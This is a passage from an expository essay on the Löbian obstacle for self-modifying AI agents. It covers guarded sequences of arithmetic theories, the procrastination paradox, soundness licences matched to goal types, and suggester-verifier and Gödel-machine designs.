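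If we try to fix the definition by counting only orderings that really are well-orderings, every D_n gets the largest possible ordinal, the least upper bound of the lengths of all computable well-orderings. To see this, take any computable well-ordering of the natural numbers, and again leave out the first number that codes a contradiction in ZF and all larger numbers. This doesn't change the ordering if ZF is consistent, but D_n proves that the result is finite and therefore a well-ordering. PA must be able to prove that the original ordering is linear, but every computable length has a description for which it can. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" gets the same ordinal, so we can't infer anything about what the successors can do from the fact that their ordinals are equal.

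A more informative measure is how far a theory can prove induction for arithmetical statements along a standard notation for ordinals. PA proves it for every length below ε₀. The ordinals ε₁, ε₂, ... are the next ones that can't be reached from smaller ordinals by adding and taking powers of ω, and ε_ω is their limit. Pakhomov and Walsh start with ACA₀, an extension of PA that also covers sets of numbers, and prove that adding soundness α times for statements about all sets of numbers gives a theory with ordinal ε_α. Schmerl's earlier work gives the same pattern for soundness schemas added to PA, so U_ω proves induction for every length below ε_ω.

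D_n can do the same, because it includes U_ω. It can't carry out induction for the length ε_ω itself, because it could then prove the consistency of U_ω, and hence its own consistency. So every D_n has the ordinal ε_ω by this measure, and the claim is correct. But this measure doesn't reflect the consistency statements that successors lose.

Fallenstein's sequence C_0, C_1, C_2, ... avoids the problem with the usual definition because its theories are sound. C_n is PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then C_(n+1) is consistent", where the condition ψ(n) uses ZFC instead of ZF. Fallenstein argues that the ordinals along this sequence must eventually become constant.

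1. C_n proves its own guard and therefore proves that C_(n+1) is consistent. So it also proves that every Π1 theorem of C_(n+1) is true.
2. The axiom that C_(n+1) adds to PA is a Π1 statement. So C_n proves this axiom, and everything else that C_(n+1) proves.
3. The ordinal of C_(n+1) therefore can't be larger than that of C_n.
4. Ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so they must be the same from some point on.

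This works for any definition of a theory's ordinal on which a theory that proves more never has a smaller ordinal. An agent that starts far enough along the sequence can have infinitely many successors whose theories all have the same ordinal as its own.

If the theories were right about all sets of numbers and each proved this of the next, their ordinals would have to decrease at every step. Walsh (2021), in *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, uses this fact to rule out endless sequences of such theories, even for some theories whose axioms no program can list, though the proof needs a somewhat stronger base theory than the earlier result of Pakhomov and Walsh. The C_n avoid this decrease because each proves only that the Π1 theorems of its successor are true.

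Fallenstein's argument doesn't determine where the ordinals become constant. Fallenstein conjectures that every C_n has the same ordinal as PA, but reports not having had time to check. With the usual definition of the ordinal, Kreisel's theorem settles the question, because adding a true arithmetical statement to PA doesn't change its ordinal. The axiom that C_n adds to PA is true because C_(n+1) is consistent, so the ordinal is ε₀ from C_0 onwards. This reasoning doesn't apply to the D_n, because some of the axioms they add to PA are false.

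## Finding the false beliefs that the reversal brings

The guarded theories are consistent, but each proves that some guard fails, which would mean that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, an agent that uses D_0 can prove a false statement about numbers and act on it.

### How D_0 proves that ZF is inconsistent

Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay's theorem gives a short proof. For every n, let E_n be D_n plus the axiom "ZF is consistent".

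1. E_n proves the guard ψ(n), because its extra axiom implies that every guard holds.
2. E_n therefore proves the soundness schema for D_(n+1). One instance is "if D_(n+1) proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent".
3. Since E_n has the axiom that ZF is consistent, it follows in E_n that D_(n+1) does not prove ZF inconsistent.
4. A new axiom contradicts a theory only if the theory already proves the axiom's negation. So E_n proves that D_(n+1) plus "ZF is consistent" is a consistent theory. That theory is E_(n+1).
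5. These steps are the same for every n, so PA can prove the general statement that every E_n proves E_(n+1) consistent.
6. By the theorem, this is impossible if E_0 is consistent. So E_0 is inconsistent.
7. E_0 is D_0 plus "ZF is consistent", so D_0 proves that ZF is inconsistent.

The same proof works for D_1, D_2 and every later theory, starting the sequence at that point.

D_0 includes the axiom "if ψ(0), then if D_1 proves that ZF is inconsistent, ZF is inconsistent", which is false if ZF is consistent. The number 0 doesn't code a proof of anything, so ψ(0) is true, and D_1 does prove that ZF is inconsistent. Agent 0 shouldn't trust this theorem, but it does because it trusts all of D_1's theorems.

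Agent 0 also falsely concludes that its line of successors will reach an agent that can't license the next one. This follows because D_0 proves both that some guard fails and that an agent whose guard fails can't license the next agent. Agent 0 can never name the agent whose guard fails, because every guard it checks holds. In effect, agent 0 takes D_0 to be some finite stage U_N of the ascending progression, for a number N that it will never find.

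### Numbers beyond all the ordinary ones

It is consistent, though it sounds contradictory, to claim that some number has a property while denying it of 0, 1, 2 and every other number one can name. Any proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of the denials, and those leave room for an exception at a larger number.

Logicians make this precise with models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with operations that serve as addition and multiplication, in which all the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model of PA. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory of this kind has a model.

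PA has other models, and *Nonstandard Arithmetic* (2020) describes a simple way to show this. Add a new symbol c to PA, along with the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and those all hold if c is a large enough ordinary number. So if PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is too, and it therefore has a model. In that model, c is greater than every ordinary number.

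Objects like c are called nonstandard numbers, and they obey all of PA's axioms. c has a next number, c + 1, and a previous number, c − 1, and one can count down from c forever without reaching an ordinary number. The induction axioms exclude some other extra objects. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* gives the example of three that follow one another in a circle, which PA rules out because no number equals itself plus 3. But no list of axioms in the language of arithmetic, however long, can exclude every nonstandard number.

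D_0 is consistent, so it also has a model. In that model, some number N codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, no ordinary number codes such a proof, so N must be nonstandard. The "proof" is then too long for anyone to write down, even with unlimited time. It exists only in the sense that N satisfies the arithmetical definition of a code for such a proof.

This can lead an agent to do something useless. *Second-Order Logic* describes a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA. The machine will run forever if PA is consistent, but there are models of PA in which it halts at a nonstandard time. Suppose a similar machine searches for a contradiction in ZF and delivers a parcel when it finds one. An agent that wants the parcel to arrive at some time can prove in D_0 that it will. The agent could build the machine and regard the job as done, even though the parcel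 will never arrive if ZF is consistent.

### The button that nobody presses

Designers can't prevent this kind of failure just by keeping their agents away from machines that search for contradictions, because a line of successors can go wrong in the same way with a task that has nothing to do with set theory.

Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. On day n, agent n can either press the button or leave it to agent n+1. Agent n first looks for a proof in D_n that some later agent will press the button. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone. Otherwise, it presses the button. Agent n can then argue as follows.

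1. Agent n+1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves the button alone, it has found a proof in D_(n+1) that some agent after it will press.
3. D_n proves that D_(n+1) is sound. So in that case, some agent after it will press.
4. Either way, some agent after agent n will press the button.

Agent n has found its proof, so it leaves the button alone. Every other agent does the same, and nobody ever presses.

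The argument assumes that each agent finds the proof that lets it wait within a time its predecessor can calculate in advance. An agent with no time limit might search forever, and would then neither press the button nor have a proof that someone else will. So each agent needs a search deadline late enough to find the proof above. Setting one isn't hard, since the proof is much the same for every agent apart from checking a slightly longer number for the guard.

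Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, one of the December 2013 workshop notes listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), is about this problem. Yudkowsky credits a general theorem to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an endless sequence extends PA and proves the soundness schema of the next, then the theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them is sound.

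The button argument is nearly a proof of this. For every theory in such a sequence, the diagonal lemma provides a statement P(n) that is true exactly when theory n fails to prove that some m greater than n satisfies P(m). P(n) corresponds to agent n pressing the button. By the four steps above, theory n does prove that some later m satisfies P(m). P(n) is therefore false for every n, so every theory in the sequence has proved something false. The proof requires a formula of arithmetic that defines the sequence, but one exists for any sequence that a program can list, and agents couldn't use any other kind.

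So a better guard can't make the reversed sequence sound. The theorem also covers Visser's 1988 sequence and any future infinite sequence in which each theory proves the full soundness of the next.

### Why each postponement looks safe

With the simpler guard "n is less than 3", the agents reason correctly and one of them presses the button. D_3 is then PA. If agent 3 finds a proof in PA that a later agent will press the button, a later agent will press it, because PA is sound. If agent 3 doesn't find a proof, it presses the button itself. Agents 0, 1 and 2 can therefore safely leave the button alone. Similarly, a line of agents that moves down an ascending progression has a last agent, which can't leave the button to a successor.

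When the guard concerns ZF, agent 0 reasons as if it were in such a line. PA can prove that any agent whose guard holds will find its proof in time and not press the button. D_0 proves that some later agent presses it, so D_0 also proves that this agent's guard fails. This gives a second proof that D_0 implies the inconsistency of ZF. It also shows that agent 0 expects some later agent to run out of licences and press the button. If ZF is consistent, there is no such agent. In a model of D_0, some agent does press the button, but on a nonstandard day that comes after every standard day (day 0, day 1, day 2 and so on).

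The unguarded sequence fails on the same example because its first theory is inconsistent. PA can prove that no agent in the sequence presses the button, so the first theory proves this too, but it also proves that some agent does.

Fallenstein and Soares present the button problem for an agent that keeps the same theory and trusts it completely. Each day the agent can press the button or do nothing, in which case its code stays the same and it faces the same choice the next day. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so it doesn't need to press it now. They point out that this informal argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, however the agent works. They also report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which tries to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities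 instead of proofs, has almost the same problem.

An agent that uses ZFC and runs into the Löbian obstacle does better. It can't prove that its future self will be right about the button, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The same lack of trust in successors that helps here also makes an agent turn down useful rewrites.

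### Does the false belief do any harm?

One possible defense of the guarded theories is that no agent will ever meet a counterexample to its false belief. D_n includes PA, which proves the right answer to any question a finite computation can settle, and D_n is consistent, so it never also proves the wrong one. An agent can search for contradictions in ZF for a billion years without finding any, and this won't contradict its belief that there is one further on. Similarly, if nobody has pressed the button by day n, someone might still press it later.

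This defence is good enough for many tasks. For example, no agent in the register task will write a wrong pair. A deadline also solves the button problem. If someone has to press the button by day 1,000, agent 1,000 can't prove that a later agent will press it in time, because no later agent could, so it has to press the button itself.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, is not much troubled by this. Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but finds that they have "a nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes fundamentally. Weaver's own alternative is openly nonstandard too. It adds symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … to the agents' theory, with axioms stating that each is one greater than the next. Ordinary numbers can't keep decreasing forever, so the symbols can only stand for nonstandard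 numbers. But the axioms are consistent, since any finite number of them are true of suitable ordinary numbers.

Weaver's agents all use the same theory and differ only in what they require before they act. The theory has a predicate for being "assertible", which means having a perfect rational justification. The first agent acts if it can prove that, given its action, it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on for κ₁ layers, that the goal will be achieved. The second agent needs a proof with only κ₂ layers, one fewer than κ₁. The extra layer lets the first agent accept the second agent's judgement. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number", and remarks that the tests for neighbouring agents are effectively equivalent because the symbols have no definite values.

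This is elegant, but I don't see how it helps with the button, because each agent is allowed to activate the next one whether or not anyone ever presses the button.

 Every agent in the line could activate its successor and leave the button alone.

The workshop's participants didn't accept the defence either. Fallenstein calls it unfortunate that the guarded theories are unsound, and offers the consistency sequence C_n, whose theories prove only true statements. Fallenstein and Soares write that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle "must take care not to reintroduce this paradox". The defence shows that an agent will never find out that it is wrong, but this helps little if the goal requires something to happen. The agent has a valid proof every day that waiting is fine, so it never sees the mistake that it might otherwise correct.

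This matters even if every real line of agents stops at some point, so that none can put off pressing the button forever. The first billion agents all find that their guards hold, so they all leave the button alone. If someone then switches off the power, the button is still unpressed.

### The same trouble with truth predicates

Demski's *Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies the same reversal to truth instead of provability. The usual way around Tarski's theorem is a tower of truth predicates, each of which covers only sentences that use lower ones. Demski reverses the order, so that truth predicate n covers sentences that use only truth predicates with higher numbers.

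Without a guard, the result appears inconsistent, because the truth predicates could be used to prove the soundness statements of the unguarded sequence. Demski therefore puts the same kind of guard in front of the axioms for each truth predicate.

The theory is still unsound, and the proof uses Yablo's paradox. For each n, the theory can check the guard and then use the first half of the paradox to prove that sentence n in Yablo's list is false. But the second half of the paradox shows that the sentences can't all be false, so the theory's theorems can't all be true. The sentences closely resemble the agents at the button, with "sentence n is true" in place of "agent n presses".

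Demski leaves open whether the guarded theory is consistent. A reply to the post adapts Hilton's consistency proof, using a slightly stronger guard that requires that no number up to n codes a contradiction. With this guard, if ZFC were inconsistent, only finitely many of the truth predicates would matter, and one could define them in turn, starting from the highest. The reply does not settle the detail of how to define which formulas use only higher predicates when a formula can refer to all the predicates at once.

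Demski thinks the theory is unlikely to be very useful even if it is consistent, because it is unsound. Demski also suspects that the consistency sequence has no truth-predicate version.

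## Choosing a weaker licence that fits the goal

The false beliefs arise because the chain uses too strong a condition. Each D_n implies that everything the next theory proves about numbers is true, including statements that no agent will ever use. A parent with a simple goal can instead require only a proof that its successor's theory is right about the kind of statements its goal involves.

### When consistency is enough

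In December 2013 Fallenstein and Paul Christiano replaced the soundness schema with a consistency statement. This gives the consistency sequence, in which C_n is PA plus the axiom "if ψ(n), then C_(n+1) is consistent", with a guard about ZFC. As with the D_n, each agent checks its own number, but it learns only that the next theory is consistent.

The proof that the D_n are consistent carries over. The only change is that, if ZFC were inconsistent, C_0 would be the top of a finite tower of consistency statements built on PA, rather than of soundness schemas.

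Unlike the D_n, the C_n are also sound, because the one axiom that C_n adds to PA is true as long as C_(n+1) is consistent, even if C_(n+1) proves false statements. The axioms of D_n, however, are true only if every theorem of D_(n+1) is true. That requires the axioms of D_(n+1) to be true, which requires the same of D_(n+2), and so on without end.

The argument by which D_0 proves ZF inconsistent also fails for the C_n. It uses the step "if D_(n+1) proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent". The inconsistency of ZF is a Σ1 statement, and a consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 statement, so the consistency of C_(n+1) alone doesn't justify the corresponding step in C_n. If ZFC is consistent, C_0 can't prove that ZFC is inconsistent, because that is false. It also can't prove that ZFC is consistent, because ZFC proves C_0 consistent, and C_0 could then infer its own consistency.

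A parent that has proved its successor's theory consistent can trust that theory's Π1 theorems, as with the valve that must never open. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". This is a Π1 goal if a computation can settle, for each time t, whether the world still exists at t, which holds if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation happens before t. Before acting, the successor proves "if I take this action, the world is never destroyed". That is also a Π1 statement, provided a computation can settle whether the agent takes the action. The parent can therefore trust the successor's proofs about its actions, including building another agent, and the line of successors can continue forever.

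These agents also get the button pressed. "Someone will press it later" is a Σ1 statement, so agent n can't rely on its successor's proof of it. Agent n presses the button itself unless it finds some other proof that a later agent will press it. If it finds one, a later agent will press the button, because C_n is sound.

The drawback of the weaker licence is that no agent in this line can approve the machine that locks a door and unlocks it at the end of a Goodstein sequence, whereas every agent that uses a D_n can. This is because C_n is PA plus a true Π1 statement, and PA can't prove that all Goodstein sequences reach zero even with every true Π1 statement added. Designers who want this theorem can put it in the base theory. The construction works for any sound base theory T, as long as ZFC can prove that the finite towers built on T are consistent. Every agent in the line can then still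 prove everything T proves.

Logicians had found sequences like this long before MIRI existed, when Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay answered Gaifman's question. Łełyk and Walsh cite Smoryński's 1985 book *Self-Reference and Modal Logic* as one source for the answer. *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength* (2026) says only that the result "seems to be independently proved" by the three. Fallenstein's note mentions none of them, so it was probably a rediscovery. The negative half of their theorem doesn't affect the C_n, because PA can't prove all the guards at once.

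### Matching the licence to the goal

A goal that requires something to happen needs a stronger licence. A theory is Σ1-sound if all its Σ1 theorems are true, and soundness for the other classes is defined the same way. If a successor has to get the button pressed, its parent must prove that the successor's theory is Σ1-sound.

The same licence covers Π2 goals such as "every request gets an answer". If a Σ1-sound theory proves this statement, then for any particular request it proves that an answer exists. This is a Σ1 theorem, so it is true. The same argument works for each request, so every request gets an answer. Łełyk and Walsh record, more generally, that Σn-soundness is equivalent to Π(n+1)-soundness. Both are equivalent to being consistent with every true Πn statement.

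A Σ2 goal has the form "there is a time after which something always holds", for example that a thermostat eventually stays at one setting forever. For such a goal, the parent must prove that the successor's theory is Σ2-sound, which also makes it Π3-sound.

| Goal | Class | What the parent must prove about the successor's theory | Can a program list an endless sequence of suitable theories? |
|---|---|---|---|
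| The valve never opens | Π1 | It is consistent | Yes, for example the C_n |
| Someone presses the button some day | Σ1 | It is Σ1-sound | Yes, but the time to check a licence grows extremely fast |
| Every request gets an answer | Π2 | It is Σ1-sound, and so Π2-sound | Yes, with the same drawback |
| The thermostat settles down for good | Σ2 | It is Σ2-sound, and so Π3-sound | No |

A suitable theory here must actually be sound for the class in question. Without that requirement, the D_n would qualify for every row, since each proves the full soundness schema of the next.

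Designers can often move a goal up the table by adding a deadline. "The thermostat never changes its setting after day 1,000" is a Π1 goal, and so is "every request gets an answer within a day". But adding a deadline changes the goal, and someone has to choose the deadline in advance.

### Goals that need something to happen

Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a sequence for the Σ1 and Π2 rows. They start from elementary arithmetic, or EA, which is much weaker than PA, and add one axiom φ_n to get theory number n. The axiom refers to IΣ2, the part of PA that allows induction only for Σ2 formulas. Roughly, φ_n makes two claims:

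- some number p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 statement;
- if one starts from EA and adds a statement of Π2-soundness p − n times, the resulting theory is still Π2-sound.

The first claim is false because IΣ2 is sound, so only a nonstandard number could serve as p. Under the second claim, theory 0 has p layers of trust, theory 1 has p − 1, and theory n has p − n. Each theory uses one layer to license the next, and the layers never run out because p is greater than every standard number.

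A false axiom normally makes a theory untrustworthy, but this one has no false Π2 consequences. The proof uses a strengthened form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By this form, a Σ1-sound theory can't prove its own Σ1-soundness, even with the help of a true Σ2 statement.

1. Let X be IΣ2 plus the false axiom "IΣ2 is not Σ1-sound". Suppose that X proves a false Π2 statement χ.
2. Then IΣ2 plus "not χ" proves that IΣ2 is Σ1-sound. But "not χ" is a true Σ2 statement, so the strengthened theorem rules this out. X is therefore Π2-sound.
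3. X proves φ_n for every ordinary n. The first claim follows from its extra axiom, and IΣ2 can prove the second by induction on the number of layers.
4. So everything that EA plus φ_n proves is also provable in X, and its Π2 theorems are true.

Agent n can build agent n+1 only after proving that p is greater than n, which ensures that there is still a layer to use. This means showing that no number from 0 to n codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 statement. For each number that codes a proof of a Σ1 statement, "there is a y such that ...", the direct method is to search for a suitable y. The search always ends because IΣ2 is sound, but it can take an extremely long time.

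The Ackermann function gives an idea of how long. *Unprovability results involving braids* (2007) explains that this function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, which is one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. IΣ1, which allows induction only for Σ1 formulas, can't prove that the Ackermann function always has a value, but IΣ2 can. IΣ2 therefore has a fairly short proof that the function has a value at 4. Under one common definition, that value is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, and an agent that checked the proof directly would have to compute it.

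The false axioms can be avoided. Łełyk and Walsh's general theorem, which modifies Visser's method, also applies to PA and Σ1-soundness. Each theory is PA plus the statement that the next theory is Σ1-sound, with a guard requiring that no number up to n codes a proof of a false Σ1 statement in a certain stronger theory. All these theories are Σ1-sound, so every added axiom is true, as with the C_n. But, as before, checking the guard means finding a witness for each Σ1 statement.

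Every sequence of Σ1-sound theories that include PA has some slow licences. Suppose every agent could find its licence within a time limit that PA can prove is always defined. Then, with a suitable search deadline, every agent at the button would find the proof that lets it wait. Nobody would press the button, so every agent would have proved a false Σ1 statement. Σ1-sound theories can't prove false Σ1 statements, so some agent must run out of time before finding its proof and press the button.

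With these theories, someone does press the button, but possibly not for a very long time. Under any usual coding, the early numbers don't code proofs, and the first one whose check is really hard probably has dozens of digits. If each agent allows itself a reasonable time to search, all the agents before that point can find their licences and leave the button alone, which would take many more days than the universe has existed. Σ1-soundness is therefore a poor guarantee for people who want the button pressed in their lifetimes, though the slow checks would hardly matter to a line of a billion agents working on some other task.

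### Why settling down for good is out of reach

Pakhomov and Walsh also proved that no program can list an endless sequence of theories in which the first is Π3-sound and each proves the Π3-soundness of the next. Their proof again works by deleting the first theory and applying Gödel's second theorem. With PA as the base theory, let DS be the statement that some program lists theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ..., all including PA, such that T_0 is Σ2-sound and each theory proves that the next is Σ2-sound. The argument then proceeds in PA plus DS.

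1. Delete T_0. Let F be the statement that every theory in the shortened sequence includes PA and proves that the next is Σ2-sound. F is true.
2. F is a Π2 statement, because it has the form "for every n there is a proof". If T_0 refuted F, it would prove a false Σ2 statement. But T_0 is Σ2-sound, so T_0 plus F is consistent.
3. T_0 proves that T_1 is Σ2-sound. So T_0 plus F proves everything that DS requires of the shortened sequence, and therefore proves DS.
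4. T_0 includes PA, so PA plus DS is consistent.

PA plus DS has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and no such sequence exists.

The theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay needed an extra condition, that PA can prove the sequence descends. In their setting T_0 is only known to be consistent, and a consistent theory may refute a true statement like F. PA's proof allowed T_0 to establish F. Here the Σ2-soundness of T_0 replaces that proof, so the theorem applies to every computable sequence. If T_0 is only Σ1-sound, step 2 fails, because Σ1-soundness guarantees consistency with true Π1 statements but not with true Π2 ones.

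A full licence includes trust in the successor's Σ2 theorems, so the theorem rules out a computable sequence of sound theories with full licences. The button argument in the previous section reaches the same conclusion and also needs only Σ2-soundness. Each P(n) there denies that a certain proof exists, so it is a Π1 statement, and "P holds for some later number" is therefore Σ2. Designers can't rescue full licences by giving up soundness only for very complicated statements, because the problem already arises for Σ2 statements, which include claims that something is "eventually always" true.

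Walsh stresses in a survey of these results that, for goals about all sets of numbers, no such sequence can exist, even one that no program can list.

### Sequences that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether a more complicated sequence could get around the theorem for Σ2-soundness. A program could still list the axioms of each theory, but no program could work out, for every n, which theory comes nth. Łełyk and Walsh showed in December 2025 that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence.

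One option is to specify the theories with a formula meaning "k is an axiom of theory n". A suitable sequence then exists, and over PA the formula can be as simple as Π1. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, could decide which sentences are axioms of which theory.

The other option is to define the sequence with a formula for "program k lists the axioms of theory n". Suppose each theory must prove that there is a next program and that whatever program comes next lists a Σ2-sound theory. A Π2 formula can define such a sequence, but no Σ2 formula can, so even a halting oracle couldn't compute it. No Σ2 formula can define the sequence either if each theory must instead prove Σ2-soundness directly for the particular program that comes next, as long as it still proves that there is a next program.

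One of Łełyk and Walsh's sequences consists of theories that are easy to write down, so the positive answer for sentences might seem to help an agent. Theory n is the base theory plus one sentence, which states that the theory described by a formula at n+1 is Σ2-sound. A program can print that sentence for any n. But the formula contains a guard condition. If the condition holds at n+1, the formula describes the theory that the successor really uses; otherwise, it describes only the base theory.

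The parent has proved something about a description of its successor. To license the successor's actual program, it must also prove that the program fits the description, which means proving that the guard holds. The guard holds only if certain Σ2 statements are true, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem implies that at infinitely many steps the parent has no such proof, since otherwise the programs would form a computable sequence of the kind the theorem rules out.

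Uncomputable sequences of programs are even less useful, because an agent has to write its successor's program before the successor can run. If the agents are programs and their surroundings are computable, someone could simulate the first agent, read off the successor it builds, simulate that one, and so on. The line of agents is then a computable sequence, so the theorem applies to it.

### Turning a preference into a "never" goal

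An agent may want to do well over time, with better and worse outcomes at each step, rather than to cause or prevent a single event. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put some goals of this kind into Π1 form, so that sound theories with consistency licences, such as the C_n, are enough.

Suppose their agent is considering a new plan that gives utilities u_0, u_1, u_2, ... at successive steps, while its fallback plan gives v_0, v_1, v_2, ..., all between 0 and 1. Each step t has a discount factor γ_t, and all the discount factors together have a finite sum. To leave its fallback plan, the agent must prove that

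γ_0·u_0 + γ_1·u_1 + γ_2·u_2 + ... ≥ γ_0·v_0 + γ_1·v_1 + γ_2·v_2 + ...

This compares two infinite sums, which no finite computation can add up term by term. But the inequality is equivalent to the following statement about finite parts of the sums. For all m and k,

(γ_0·u_0 + ... + γ_m·u_m) + (γ_(m+1) + γ_(m+2) + ...) ≥ γ_0·v_0 + ... + γ_k·v_k.

The left side uses the maximum utility of 1 for every step after m, so it is never less than the new plan's real total. The right side includes only what the fallback has earned up to step k, so it is never more than the fallback's real total. So if the new plan is at least as good as the fallback, the inequality holds for every m and k. If the new plan is worse, the inequality fails once m and k are large enough, because the sum of the remaining discount factors shrinks towards zero.

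For example, let the discount factors be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The fallback earns 1 at step 0 and nothing afterwards, for a total of 1/2. A new plan earns nothing at steps 0 and 1, then 1 at every later step. After the first two steps, the new plan's total can be at most 1/4, which is less than the fallback's 1/2, so two steps are enough to reject it.

The statement is Π1 if a computation can check the inequality for any given m and k. Fallenstein and Soares therefore assume that the utilities, the discount factors and the sum of all the discount factors are computable rational numbers. The agent can then find the sum of the remaining discount factors by subtracting those already used from the total. The assumption about the total is a real restriction, because an infinite sum of computable rational numbers isn't always computable.

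The weaker licence is enough partly because the agent asks only for "at least as good". "Strictly better" is a Σ1 statement, because if one plan is strictly better, some finite computation will show it. An agent that insisted on strict improvement would need a licence from the second row of the table.

Discounting also removes the reason to put off pressing the button. If pressing earns 1 at the step when it happens and nothing else earns anything, pressing now is worth 1/2 and leaving it to the next agent is worth at most 1/4. But this agent cares when someone presses the button, while the original goal did not depend on the timing. Summing over infinitely many steps requires some such preference, since equal weights would add up to infinity.

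The designers can choose how strong the preference is. With the factors 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the first thirty steps counts for less than a billionth of the total. If step t instead gets 1/((t+1)(t+2)), starting from t = 0, the factors are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These also add up to 1, but those later steps count for 1/31 of the total.

Fallenstein and Soares call this a partial solution. It can't express every goal in the table exactly. For instance, if we reward the thermostat for each step at which it keeps its setting, the comparison between two plans is a Π1 statement. But the agent could then prefer a thermostat that changes its setting once every thousand steps forever to one that changes constantly for the first hundred steps and then never changes again.

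## Deciding whether successors need such a chain at all

An agent needs a descending sequence of theories only under certain assumptions. One is that it approves a successor only after proving that the successor will serve the goal. Another is that it gives this approval in advance, so it has to trust proofs that the successor hasn't found yet. The last are that each agent reasons in one fixed theory, uses ordinary logic, and treats its theorems as true when it acts. Designers could drop any of these.

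### Checking each proof as it arrives

Suppose the successor in the register task can't write to the registers. Instead, it sends its parent the numbers 2 and 6 with a proof of Right(2, 6), and the parent checks the proof line by line before writing them. The parent has now proved Right(2, 6) in its own theory, so it needs no soundness schema, and both agents can use the same axioms. It doesn't matter how the successor found the proof or whether its program is full of mistakes, because an invalid proof fails the check.

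Fallenstein and Soares's agent with a fallback plan works this way. They call the design a suggester-verifier architecture. After each observation, the suggester, an intelligent program that nobody fully trusts, proposes an action and a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of the fallback, which might be to do nothing. (Expected utility is the average payoff, weighted by probability. The agent needs a definition of it in the language of set theory but never has to calculate it.) If the verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback. Ben Goertzel had described the aim of AI safety as a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the agent beneficial, and the verifier and fallback are meant to keep it from being destructive.

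If the parent checks every proof, it has to keep running and approve everything the successor does. A successor on Mars would wait at least six minutes for each approval while signals travel to Earth and back. The successor also has to write its proofs in the parent's theory, since the parent can't act on a proof from a stronger theory without trusting that theory. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that a system which must attach a proof to each action can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. If the system is instead checked after every rewrite, it must either stop during the check or let the new version act before the check is done.

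The verifier also has to stay in place. The designers can let the suggester change freely because the verifier will catch any bad proof it produces. But if the agent wants to build a machine that acts without this verifier, it has to approve that machine's future proofs unseen, and the Löbian obstacle returns. Fallenstein and Soares show that if the machine used the same theory as the agent, then by Löb's theorem the agent could complete the soundness step only if its theory already proved that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. The new fallback would then be the worst policy available.

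### Why Gödel machines meet the same obstacle

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. It makes a rewrite once it has proved that doing so is better than continuing as it is. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester-verifier agent.

Such a machine can't prove that a new version using the same theory is consistent, so it runs into the Löbian obstacle like any other agent that acts on proofs. It could restrict itself to versions with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

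The machine also can't predict what will happen if it carries on without the rewrite. Suppose that a rewrite would certainly earn 15 dollars, while the best possible policy would earn 20. To make the rewrite, the machine has to prove that carrying on would earn less than 15. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the verifier might later accept a faulty proof in favour of any policy, including the one that earns 20 dollars. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the rewrite is better.

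Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove any action strictly better than its fallback, which seems slightly too strong. If an action earns the full 20 dollars today and any delay costs a dollar, the machine can prove that acting now is better, whatever its theory might prove tomorrow. But the machine can rarely prove that nothing could beat a given rewrite.

### One theory for every agent

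Changing what the theorems mean can let all the agents share a theory. Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss in their 2013 paper, adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Under its further axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves something about κ, then the same is true of κ − 1. Each agent acts only after proving that, say, a valve will stay shut for the next κ steps. If it builds a successor with the same rule, the axioms guarantee that the valve will stay shut for κ − 1 steps after the hand-over. The parent can directly check the one step that the hand-over takes, which brings the total to κ. The axioms are true whichever natural number κ stands for, so someone outside the system can conclude that the valve will stay shut forever. The agents themselves can't conclude this, though agents that use the C_n can. They can't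 even prove that κ is greater than 0, because their theory would then prove its own consistency.

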